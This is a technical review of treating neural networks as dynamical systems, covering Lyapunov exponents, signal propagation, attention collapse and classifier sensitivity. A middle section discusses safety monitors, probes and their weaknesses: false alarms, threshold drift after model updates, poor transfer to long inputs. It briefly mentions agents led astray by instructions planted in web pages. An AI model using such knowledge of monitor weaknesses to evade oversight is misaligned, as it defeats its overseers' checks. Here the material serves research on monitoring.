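# Dynamical-systems measures of neural networks as tools for interpretability and monitoring

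## Treating a neural network as a dynamical system

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A dynamical system is anything whose current state determines its next state by some rule, such as a pendulum, a planet in orbit or the weather. Physicists and mathematicians have spent more than a century working out when such systems settle down, when they repeat themselves, and when two almost identical starting states end up far apart. A neural network also fits this definition, because each layer's output determines the next layer's. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) traces one line of research on networks as dynamical systems back to 1988, when the physicists Sompolinsky,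 Crisanti and Sommers described a chaotic phase in networks with random connections.

A language model's internal state consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. Measures from dynamical systems are attractive for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because they reduce these numbers to something like a single rate of growth or decay. Computing that rate requires no labelled examples or list of concepts to look for, but the rate may be too general to help answer any particular question about the model.

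### States, maps and attractors

A *state* is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. A *map* is a rule that takes each state to the next, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states that comes of applying the map over and over. The usual small example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a model of an animal population. Its state is one number x between 0 and 1, the population as a share of its maximum, and its rule is

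next x = r · x · (1 − x),

where r is a fixed growth rate.

With r = 2.5 and a starting value of 0.2, the next two values are 0.4 and 0.6, and every later value is 0.6. The value 0.6 is a *fixed point* because the map sends it to itself. The slope of the map there is −0.5, so a small deviation from 0.6 halves and changes sign at every step. Every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.6, which makes 0.6 an *attractor* and that interval its *basin*. Zero is also a fixed point, but the slope there is 2.5, so nearby states move away from it.

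At r = 3.3 the fixed point no longer attracts anything, and almost every trajectory ends up alternating between about 0.479 and 0.824. This *cycle* is also an attractor. At r = 4 a typical trajectory never settles or repeats, but it stays within the interval. The gap between two neighbouring trajectories doubles per step on average, so a difference of one millionth grows to roughly the size of the interval in twenty steps. *Chaos* is motion that stays within bounds, never repeats, and separates nearby trajectories exponentially. A rule that doubles x at each step also separates neighbours exponentially, but it is not chaotic because x grows without bound.

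All of this assumes that the same rule applies at every step, for arbitrarily many steps. Neural networks do not fit this assumption neatly, and how far they depart from it depends on what counts as a step.

### Layer time, training time and generation time

Farid separates three sequences along which a language model changes state. In *layer time*, one step is one layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold one vector for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Every layer reads those vectors and adds an update to them, so that

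state after layer ℓ + 1 = state after layer ℓ + update computed by layer ℓ + 1.

A token's *residual stream* is the running vector that each layer updates. Part of the update comes from attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and part from a small network that processes each token separately. Because attention makes the vectors depend on one another, the state of the system is the whole collection of vectors, and the tokens behave rather like interacting particles.

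Layer time is awkward to work with because it is short and its rule keeps changing. A forward pass, meaning one run from input to output, has between 6 and about 100 layers and stops at the last one whether or not the state has settled. Each layer also has its own weights, so there is no single map to iterate. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) adds that the number of neurons may differ from layer to layer, in which case the states before and after a step are in different spaces. Transformers avoid this last problem because their residual stream has a constant width. Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, also avoid the problem of changing weights, so the classical questions about fixed points and cycles make much more sense for them.

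In *training time* the state is the full set of weights, millions to billions of numbers, and one step is one update by the optimizer. In the simplest case, gradient descent, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of the loss),

where the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are and η is the learning rate, or step size. If every step uses all the data and the same η, this is a proper fixed map. Much of the theory comes from that setting, including work on the *edge of stability*, the regime in which the largest curvature of the loss stays near the limit set by the step size. Large training runs work differently. Each step uses a fresh random batch of data, the learning rate follows a schedule, and common optimizers rescale the gradient using its recent history. The map moves while the state is moving.

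In *generation time* one step is one new token. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, a random draw based on those scores picks one, and that token joins the text the model reads at the next step. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the top-scoring token. Here the rule does stay fixed, since the weights do not change while the model writes. The state is the entire text so far, which grows by one token per step, so the system can never return to an earlier state. Even a model that repeats the same sentence forever is in a new, longer state after each token, so claims about loops and attractors in generated text are claims about the most recent tokens.

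*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) deals with this by modelling a window of fixed length that drops its oldest entry whenever it gains a new one. The state then has a constant size and could in principle recur. The paper tracks the newest token's vector from step to step. The fixed window is a reasonable idealisation, though a real model drops nothing until the text exceeds its context limit.

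The three sequences are nested. Producing one token takes a complete run through the layers, and so does computing one gradient. Each training step then slightly changes the map that the other two sequences use. A word like "stable" can therefore mean three different things about the same model: that a small change to an activation dies out before the last layer, that the optimizer does not diverge, or that generated text continues much as it would have without one odd word.

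Some concepts carry over better than others. Farid compared fifteen ideas from nonlinear dynamics with each of the three sequences and marked each match as proved in a model, measured in trained networks, or conjectured. For layer time, six of the fifteen entries, including cycles and phase transitions, have only a question mark because Farid found no study that tested them. Generation time has four such gaps and training time has one. The phase-transition gap for layer time may be permanent, at least in ordinary transformers, because they have too few layers for a transition to become sharp.

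### Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

Sensitivity to small changes is the dynamical-systems idea that applies best to short sequences. Adding a tiny vector to a state changes the next state by approximately that vector multiplied by a matrix called the *Jacobian*. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is the rate at which output i changes with input j. By the chain rule, the K-step Jacobian is the product of the K one-step Jacobians.

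A matrix applied to every nudge of length 1 turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, longer in some directions and shorter in others. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the *singular values* of the matrix. The largest of them, s, is the greatest stretching that any nudge can undergo. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is then

Λ = (1/K) · ln s,

the average logarithmic rate of growth per step in the most stretched direction. A positive value means growth and a negative value means decay. In the logistic map at r = 2.5, nudges near the fixed point halve at each step and the exponent is ln 0.5, about −0.69. At r = 4 the long-run exponent is ln 2, about +0.69. With a positive exponent, a nudge of size δ in the worst direction reaches size 1 after roughly ln(1/δ)/Λ steps, as long as the straight-line approximation holds that far.

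Textbooks usually define the exponent as a limit over infinitely many steps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a transformer has finitely many layers, so the limit does not exist and only finite-time quantities are available. Storm and colleagues note that the exponent at finite depth depends on the input, whereas the limiting exponent does not. This dependence is useful for monitoring, because a quantity with the same value for every input can't be used to distinguish strange inputs from ordinary ones. However, a positive finite-time exponent is not evidence of chaos, which requires bounded, non-repeating motion over a long run.

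It also matters whether the exponent describes one layer or all the layers together. For example, suppose a two-layer network acts on two numbers, and each layer has the Jacobian diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first number and halves the second. The combined Jacobian is diag(4, 0.25), whose largest singular value is 4, so the exponent is (1/2) ln 4 = ln 2.

With a 90-degree rotation between the layers, a nudge along the first direction doubles in length, turns to point along the second direction, and then halves, while a nudge along the second direction halves, turns, and then doubles. Every nudge keeps its original length, so both combined singular values are 1 and the exponent is 0, even though each layer still stretches one direction by a factor of 2.

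| Rotation between the layers | Largest stretching by either layer | Largest stretching by both together | Exponent over the two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 45° | 2 | 2.99 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The *per-layer exponent*, the logarithm of the largest stretching by one layer alone, is ln 2 in all three rows. The *whole-stack exponent* is the logarithm of the largest stretching by all layers together, divided by the number of layers, and it falls from ln 2 to zero. It cannot exceed the average of the per-layer exponents, and it equals that average only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. The middle row shows that moderate misalignment reduces the whole-stack exponent fairly little. Still, one cannot conclude from per-layer exponents alone that anything grows as it passes through the network.

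In practice, researchers don't write these matrices out in full, because even sixteen tokens with 768 numbers each give a Jacobian of about 151 million entries. Farid instead used power iteration, which starts with a random nudge, pushes it forward through the layers, pulls the result back through the transposed Jacobian, rescales it, and repeats. The nudge gradually turns towards the most stretched direction, and ten rounds were enough for the estimates. This takes little computation for a laboratory study of a small model, but it would take a lot for a monitor that has to check every token of a model in daily use.

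### What feature-level methods do

Most interpretability researchers instead start by asking what a given pattern of activity represents. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and a *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that represents something nameable, such as French text or a request for medical advice.

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

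score = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for one class and near 0 for the other. Here h is the activation vector and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once fitted, the probe costs one multiplication per coordinate of an activation that the model has computed anyway. It also needs labels, and it looks only for the property it was fitted to.

*Sparse autoencoders* are trained without labels. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number or size of the non-zero entries, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each entry then corresponds to one concept, which people (or other models) name afterwards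 by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows in advance. Sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons inside a transformer's layers form as sparse a set of features as the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

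A probe or an autoencoder can show that a model's activations carry some information, but not whether the model uses it. One way to test this is *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, can take the direction from the decoder of a trained autoencoder.

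The two traditions overlap in places. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many texts and positions and uses the result to translate an internal state into words. According to the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, the lens favours directions along which small changes grow across layers, hold steady from token to token, and have similar effects in different contexts. Measuring growth can therefore help identify directions that can be translated into words, although a Lyapunov exponent alone is not enough because it measures how much a state stretches, not what the stretched direction means.

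### How to score a monitor

Whatever a monitor measures, it usually raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that set off an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate means little without the other. Accuracy is even less informative, because if one response in a hundred fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

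Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But Gao (2026) stresses in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator eventually has to pick a threshold. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that reached an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the high-stakes requests. If one response in a hundred were a failure, a monitor with those two rates would catch 64 of the 100 failures in 10,000 responses and raise 495 false alarms.

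Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, then ten checks during one task produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and twenty checks 64% of the time. Real checks on one task are rarely independent, so Gao recommends setting the false-alarm limit for the whole task.

AUROC does not measure how early a monitor raises an alarm. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that degenerate into endless repetition, and marked the *onset*, the first token of the loop. A monitor can classify the finished response, detect the loop once it has started, or raise an *early warning* before the onset. Only an early warning leaves time to prevent the failure. The *lead* is the distance between the first alarm and the onset.

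The difference is large in practice. Every degenerate response in De Negri and colleagues' data ran to the token limit, so a rule that checked only whether a response had hit the limit reached an almost perfect AUROC but could not give any advance warning. In one of their models, linear probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, yet at a fixed false-alarm rate, the best layer flagged seven times as much of the stretch just before the onset as the worst layer did. They also compare each monitor with alarms placed at random, because a random alarm will often come "early" if the failure comes late. Few studies of dynamical measures report all of these figures, which limits how well the measures can be compared with probes.

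### Three practical uses

Besides interpretability, people might want dynamical measures for three jobs. One is catching unusual behaviour while a model is running, such as a false statement, a repetition loop, or an agent starting to follow instructions planted in a web page. The relevant sequences are layer time and generation time, and the hope is that sensitivity or the shape of the trajectory changes when the behaviour does. Probes are already used for some of this monitoring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their research informed the probes that Google now uses against misuse of its Gemini models. To improve on probes, a dynamical measure would have to catch things they miss or work without the labels they need.

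Another use for these measures is predicting instability in training, where a failed run can waste a great deal of computing. Existing methods leave more room for improvement here. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor, a standard machine-learning model that uses statistics of the training curves, caught 41% of the failures. The comparison excludes one threshold rule because it used the same quantity that was used to label many of the failures. For the failures the best monitor caught, the median time between warning and failure was 60% of the run's budget. The curvature of the loss, which is a dynamical measure, is a natural candidate for a better signal.

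The remaining task is detecting distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. In principle, an unfamiliar input might stretch or contract differently as it passes through the layers, and a Lyapunov exponent could measure that without anyone having to define "unfamiliar". Shift can also make the monitors themselves less reliable. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary model updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed the AUROC. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. A threshold on a Lyapunov exponent would presumably also need resetting after an update,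 because new weights change the Jacobians.

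## Theory of untrained networks: how signals survive depth

A network begins training with random weights. Engineers choose only the distribution these weights are drawn from, mainly its variance, but that choice can determine whether a very deep network learns anything. If each layer slightly shrinks the differences between inputs, then after a hundred layers a photograph of a cat and one of a dog produce almost identical activations, and the last layers can barely distinguish them. Signal propagation theory describes when this happens. It is probably the most complete mathematical theory of layer time, because when weights are random, a few averages can describe thousands of neurons.

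### The size of a signal

Consider a fully connected network with N neurons in every layer. Neuron i of the next layer receives

next zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · φ(zⱼ) + bᵢ,

where φ is the nonlinear function, for example tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights Wᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance σw²/N, and the biases bᵢ have variance σb².

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens when N is very large. Each zᵢ is then a sum of many independent random terms, so it is close to Gaussian with mean zero. The term from neuron j contributes a variance of (σw²/N) · φ(zⱼ)², and all N terms together contribute σw² times the layer's average of φ². In a very wide layer that average equals its expected value. The signal size q, meaning the mean square of the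 z values in a layer, therefore follows

next q = σw² · E[φ(√q · ζ)²] + σb²,

where ζ is a standard Gaussian number and E is the average over it. Physicists call this a *mean-field* theory because each neuron responds only to the average of the others.

The recursion also removes one of the difficulties with layer time. Each layer has its own weights, but all layers share the same σw and σb, so the map for q is the same at every layer and can have fixed points. With tanh and non-zero biases, it has exactly one stable fixed point, q*. In simulations by Poole and colleagues, q often came within 1% of q* after four layers, so the network quickly loses information about the size of its input.

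### Order, chaos and the edge between them

A network can forget the size of an input and still be useful, but it has to keep different inputs apart. Let c be the correlation between the z values of two inputs, with c = 1 if they point in the same direction and c = 0 if they are perpendicular. Once both sizes have settled at q*, the same argument gives

next c = (σw² · E[φ(u₁) · φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*,

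where u₁ = √q* · ζ₁ and u₂ = √q* · (c · ζ₁ + √(1 − c²) · ζ₂) are two Gaussian numbers with correlation c. The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, since identical inputs stay identical. Whether it attracts nearby values depends on the slope of the map there, which is

χ₁ = σw² · E[φ′(√q* · ζ)²].

This slope, χ₁, is also the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs. If the inputs differ by a tiny amount δⱼ at neuron j, they differ at neuron i of the next layer by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · φ′(zⱼ) · δⱼ. The variance of this difference is σw² times the average of φ′² times the average of δ², and the first two terms multiply to χ₁.

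Neighbouring inputs converge when χ₁ is below 1, the *ordered phase*, and separate when χ₁ is above 1, the *chaotic phase*. Tanh is bounded, which limits the separation, so c settles at some value below 1 and every pair of inputs ends up equally dissimilar. Both phases destroy information about which inputs resembled each other. The boundary between them, χ₁ = 1, is the *edge of chaos*. For tanh it is a curve that starts at σw² = 1 with no biases and passes close to σw² = 2 with σb² = 0.104.

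The Lyapunov exponent for a small random perturbation is ½ ln χ₁ per layer. The factor of ½ appears because χ₁ measures growth in squared distance. Poole and colleagues call the chaotic phase "transient chaos" because the dynamics stop at the last layer.

The widely used ReLU function, φ(z) = max(0, z), has a slope of 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. A Gaussian with mean zero is positive half the time, so χ₁ = σw²/2 whatever the signal size, and the critical value is σw² = 2. The size recursion becomes

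next q = (σw²/2) · q + σb².

At σw² = 2, any bias variance would add to q at every layer, so the biases must be zero to keep q bounded. With zero biases, fifty layers shrink q to about 0.5% of its starting value if σw² = 1.8 and multiply it by 117 if σw² = 2.2. The standard initialisation for ReLU networks, named after Kaiming He, uses σw² = 2.

For ReLU, however, criticality guarantees less than for tanh. Without biases, changing σw² only rescales the activations, so the correlation between two inputs follows the same path at every σw². For two perpendicular inputs, the correlation rises to 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.74 after five, and continues towards 1. Setting σw² = 2 therefore keeps the sizes of signals and gradients steady, but the angles between inputs still shrink with depth.

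### How far a difference can travel

In the ordered phase, each layer multiplies a small value of 1 − c by χ₁. After ℓ layers the remaining share is χ₁^ℓ, or equivalently e^(−ℓ/ξ), where

ξ = −1/ln χ₁

is the *depth scale*, the number of layers over which the difference falls to about 37% of its value. It rises steeply near the edge of chaos.

| χ₁ | Depth scale ξ | Share of a small squared difference left after 100 layers | 6ξ |
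|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 layers | 0.003% | 57 layers |
| 0.99 | 99.5 layers | 37% | 597 layers |
| 0.999 | 999.5 layers | 90% | 5,997 layers |

In the chaotic phase, the relevant fixed point lies below c = 1, and the slope of the correlation map at that point sets the depth scale ξ. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite. Differences still shrink there if φ is smooth and curved, but only about as fast as 1/ℓ.

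Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, predicted that a network should be trainable only if its depth is not much larger than the depth scale ξ. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σw² between 1 and 4 and σb² = 0.05, on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). The networks that learned were those with up to about 6ξ layers. This limit stayed about the same when they changed the dataset, the optimizer or the length of training.

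Schoenholz and colleagues derived the factor of six from their experimental results. A signal that crosses six depth scales shrinks by a factor of about 400, and they had no explanation for why networks can still train with that much shrinkage but not with more. The trained networks reached a modest 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the experiment tested only whether they could fit their training data.

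A second experiment used dropout, which randomly silences some neurons during training. Because different neurons are silent each time, two identical inputs produce different outputs. So c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, the sharp transition disappears, and ξ stays finite for every choice of variances. Gradient sizes can still remain stable, because for a single input dropout acts like a larger weight variance. Schoenholz and colleagues could therefore test whether training depends only on stable gradient sizes or also on preserving the similarities between inputs, two conditions that nearly coincide without dropout. Silencing only 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, as predicted from ξ, which suggests that both conditions are necessary.

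### Gradients and dynamical isometry

Training adjusts each weight using a gradient computed backwards from the output. This backward pass uses the same slopes φ′ as the forward pass and the transposes of the same weight matrices, so each layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by χ₁, just as it multiplies the mean square of a small difference in the forward pass. Gradients shrink exponentially in the ordered phase and grow exponentially in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks of 240 layers, where the gradients followed the predicted exponential over many orders of magnitude. Their derivation assumes that the backward pass uses random weights independent of those in the forward pass. This is false, but the measurements suggest that the error is small.

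The network's Jacobian from input to output has one singular value per direction, and the mean of their squares is χ₁^L for L layers. Setting χ₁ = 1 therefore fixes this mean at 1, but not the individual singular values. A hundred singular values could all be 1, or one could be 10 and the other ninety-nine 0, in which case the network loses the signal in almost every direction. *Dynamical isometry* is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1.

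Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the full distribution of singular values for several critical networks. With Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows in proportion to depth even when χ₁ = 1. For ReLU it is about 2e · L, so the largest singular value of a 100-layer network is about 23 and the whole-stack exponent is (ln 23)/100, or about 0.03. By random-matrix theory, one such layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2.4, a per-layer exponent of 0.88. The whole-stack exponent is much smaller because the directions that random layers stretch most rarely line up from one layer to the next.

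Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate vectors without distorting them, remove part of the spread in singular values. They are not enough to bring ReLU networks close to isometry, because half of the neurons still block any small change. A tanh network with orthogonal weights can come close if it is also initialized on the edge of chaos near σw² = 1, where signals are small and tanh is almost linear.

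Pennington and colleagues tested three critical designs with 200 layers on CIFAR-10, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights, averaging over 30 random starts and choosing the best learning rate for each. All had χ₁ = 1, so the older theory would not have distinguished them. The orthogonal tanh network with σw² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and the ranking was the same with four different optimizers. The networks that learned fastest and generalised best started with small but non-zero signals, not with perfect isometry, and they also kept their singular values closest together later in training. At exactly zero signal size tanh is linear, and a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

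### How residual connections soften the transition

The networks so far replace their state at every layer. A residual network, like a transformer, instead adds an update to its state, so part of the input always passes straight through. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) repeats the mean-field calculation for this case. In tanh networks, the correlation between two inputs still approaches a fixed value, but as a power of depth rather than exponentially. Gradients can't vanish, and they grow roughly like e^√L with depth L, much slower than exponentially. Their growth slows because the accumulating updates enlarge the state, which pushes more tanh units into their flat regions, so later layers stretch differences less and less.

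A residual network therefore stays near the edge of chaos for many layers without precise tuning. Its best weight variance depends on depth, so a fixed recipe such as He's cannot be optimal for every network. On MNIST, Yang and Schoenholz could predict from the initial variances which of two residual networks would do better on test images after training. The predictor was the growth of gradients for tanh networks and how far apart the network pulled two inputs for ReLU networks. Their networks lacked normalisation and convolutional layers, so the predictions do not transfer directly to the residual networks used for images.

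Residual connections also offer a much simpler way to achieve isometry. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, multiply each update by a trainable number that starts at zero. At the first step the network copies its input to its output, so every singular value is exactly 1, whatever the nonlinearity. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of up to 10,000 layers to fit CIFAR-10, and transformers of 120 layers.

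### Attention and rank collapse

In a transformer, the most important comparison is between tokens of the same text. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors. At a typical initialisation the weights are nearly equal, so every token receives nearly the same average. If this repeats over many layers, all the token vectors become identical and the matrix they form has rank one. Researchers call this process *rank collapse*. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proved that without residual connections the collapse is doubly exponential in depth, meaning that the rate at which differences between tokens decay itself grows exponentially.

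Collapse also blocks learning in the *query* and *key* projections, the two learned projections of each token that attention uses to compute its weights. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the queries or keys cannot affect the output. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved that the gradients for the query and key weights are then zero.

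They also showed that residual connections only delay the problem. Their calculation assumes equal attention weights, ignores normalisation and treats the small per-token networks as linear. If α is the strength of each update relative to the residual stream, and the n tokens start out perpendicular and equally long, their formulas give a correlation between tokens after L layers of

(A − 1) / (A − 1 + n), with A = (1 + α²)^L.

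For 100 tokens and α = 1, the correlation is 0.24 after five layers, 0.91 after ten and 0.98 after twelve. If α is 1/√L, A never exceeds e ≈ 2.72 at any depth, and the correlation stays below 0.02. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same scaling by a separate calculation and adds that dropout also prevents full collapse. But dropout keeps the vectors distinct partly by adding noise, and the experiments of Schoenholz and colleagues suggest that differences due to noise don't help training.

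The assumption of equal attention weights hides a second failure. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, dropped it by noticing that a row of random attention weights has the same mathematical form as the Random Energy Model, a solved model from the physics of disordered materials. Let T be the number of tokens, and write the standard deviation of the attention scores as β · √(ln T), where β depends on the scale of the query and key weights. For very long texts the behaviour changes abruptly at

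β_c = √(2 / (q · (q − p))),

where q is the mean squared size of the token vectors and p is their average overlap. For perpendicular vectors of unit size, β_c is √2.

Below β_c, attention is spread evenly and the danger is rank collapse, which strong enough residual connections prevent. Above β_c, each token attends to a handful of others, chosen by the random weights rather than the text. At twice the critical value, each token in effect attends to about two others, regardless of text length. Residual connections do not fix this concentration of attention, called *entropy collapse*. The usable settings therefore have small query and key weights and a residual strength above some minimum, which rises with depth. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the critical standard deviation is about 3.7, while standard initialisation gives about 1, so ordinary transformers start below β_c, where rank collapse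 is the concern.

Giorlandino and Goldt used these equations to map which settings of a 60-layer BERT model (a transformer that reads a whole text at once) should be trainable and which should lead to rank or entropy collapse. They then trained two models from each of these three regions on short children's stories. The models with rank or entropy collapse failed to learn, and the others succeeded. Six models is a small sample, but they had calculated the boundaries in advance and fitted no constants afterwards. In practice, transformers are more stable when normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, comes before each block's computation (*pre-norm*) than when it comes after the addition to the residual stream (*post-norm*). The equations are consistent with this, because they predict that rank collapse sets in much later with pre-norm.

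The theory fits text-generating models less well because each token attends only to earlier tokens. The first few tokens therefore average over very few others and do not collapse like the rest, so the equations describe only tokens late in a long text.

### Finite width moves the edge

All these calculations treat layers as infinitely wide. In a real layer of N neurons, the average over neurons fluctuates around its expected value, and researchers disagreed about whether this moves the edge of chaos. Two theoretical expansions showed no shift of order 1/N, but several groups saw the transition in simulations at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory predicts.

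Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, attributes the disagreement to two different averages. The expansions calculated means over many networks, while the simulations followed individual networks. At finite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by a slightly random factor. Suppose for illustration that the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The mean squared distance over many networks stays constant, since the factors average 1. In a typical network, however, the two factors occur equally often, so the squared distance is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 every two layers and falls to about 6% of its initial value after twenty layers. The mean doesn't fall because a few networks have extremely large distances.

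For a typical network, the logarithm of the squared distance changes on average by ln χ₁ + a₁/N per layer, where a₁ is a negative number that depends on φ and q*. Distances therefore stay constant only if χ₁ is slightly above 1, which raises the critical weight variance. For tanh with σb² = 0.05, the increase is about 8/N. At a width of 64, the formula gives 0.12 and simulations give 0.14. The critical point for the mean moves in the opposite direction. Caesar also proved that the size of a gradient starting in a random direction has exactly the same distribution as the distance between two nearby inputs, at any width and without assuming fresh backward weights. The same correction therefore works for both. In a tanh network of width 64, the median squared gradient falls over 96 layers to 8% of its initial value at the uncorrected edge and to 83% at the corrected edge.

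Correcting the edge has a modest effect on training. Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks per setting on MNIST, each with 96 layers of width 64. Networks at the corrected edge reached 90.3% accuracy and those at the uncorrected edge 89.3%, a difference within the error. Networks using a common older rule, σw² = 1, reached 71.3%. Most of the advantage over that rule came from choosing a good point along the edge and scaling the first layer properly. The correction matters mainly for deep, narrow networks, because the size of the effect depends on depth divided by width. With a₁ = −1.7, the value for this tanh network, a hundred layers shrink the typical squared distance by a factor of 14 at width 64, but by only 4% at width 4,096.

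### What the theory leaves out

Signal propagation theory is good at ruling out designs before training. It needs only the depth, the width, the nonlinearity, the initial variances and the strength of the residual connections, and several of its predictions have held up in training experiments. A favourable prediction is weaker evidence, because a network that behaves well at initialization can still fail later. For example, *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) reports rank collapse early in training at a high learning rate. The section on small-scale training experiments covers this and other instabilities.

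The equations do not include the training data. A network about to learn translation and one about to learn chess have the same χ₁ if they share a design, so χ₁ cannot be used to predict what either will learn. It describes a random function, and training starts to invalidate that description almost immediately. For very long texts, Giorlandino and Goldt's theory predicts zero gradients for the query and key weights throughout the usable region, yet those models do train. The first update changes the token embeddings through the residual connections, which breaks the symmetry the prediction relied on. According to *Neural networks*, a 2023 review of the physics of learning by Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, studies of untrained and simplified models have provided only the "first elements of answers" about why depth helps. Exponents measured in trained language models change during training,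 as a later section describes.

The infinite-width theory also can't help spot unusual inputs, because it gives every input the same exponent. Storm and colleagues point out that at finite width, some inputs can have large positive exponents even if the average over inputs is zero.

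## Trained classifiers: are they most sensitive at the decision boundary?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A trained network can be unusually sensitive there, since two inputs on opposite sides can be almost identical and still need different outputs. Early experiments on small networks supported this idea, but a theory from 2026 shows that it holds only under certain conditions, which depend on the loss function, the number of classes and the layer measured. When it holds, a map of Lyapunov exponents over the input space would also show where the boundary lies.

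### Ridges in the input plane

Storm and colleagues began with 40,000 points in a plane, each labelled +1 or −1 according to which side of a circle it lay on. They used 90% of the points to train fully connected tanh networks of various depths and widths, minimising the squared difference between output and label. All the networks reached at least 98% accuracy. For each point in the plane, they then computed the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer and used it to calculate the whole-stack exponent.

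In narrow, deep networks, the exponents formed a ridge of large positive values along the circle, with much lower values on either side. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so the small input change that altered the hidden state most also moved the input directly toward the other class. In fluid mechanics, similar ridges mark the lines from which nearby particles move apart.

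As the networks got deeper, the ridge sharpened at first, but then the total stretching on it levelled off, because the output only has to change by about 1 over the typical gap between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. If that gap were 0.01, a stretching factor of about 100 would be enough. The exponent would then be (ln 100)/10, or 0.46, in a network of 10 layers and 0.09 in a network of 50, although both stretch the gap equally. Exponents from networks of different depths are therefore hard to compare unless one multiplies each by its network's number of layers.

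The ridges faded as the layers became wider. In very wide networks, the largest singular value was nearly the same for every input, yet the networks classified well. Storm and colleagues explain that a wide layer with random weights already spreads the inputs over so many dimensions that a linear output layer can separate them. To check this, they froze random hidden weights in networks with two hidden layers and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the width increased, though training all the weights still gave a lower error.

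Widening a network does not always remove the peak in sensitivity near the decision boundary. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a network magnifies a small patch of inputs, which is the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values rather than the largest one alone. The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 neurons and were trained on points separated by a wavy line. Magnification peaked near the boundary, and the peak followed the line much better with 250 neurons than with 5.

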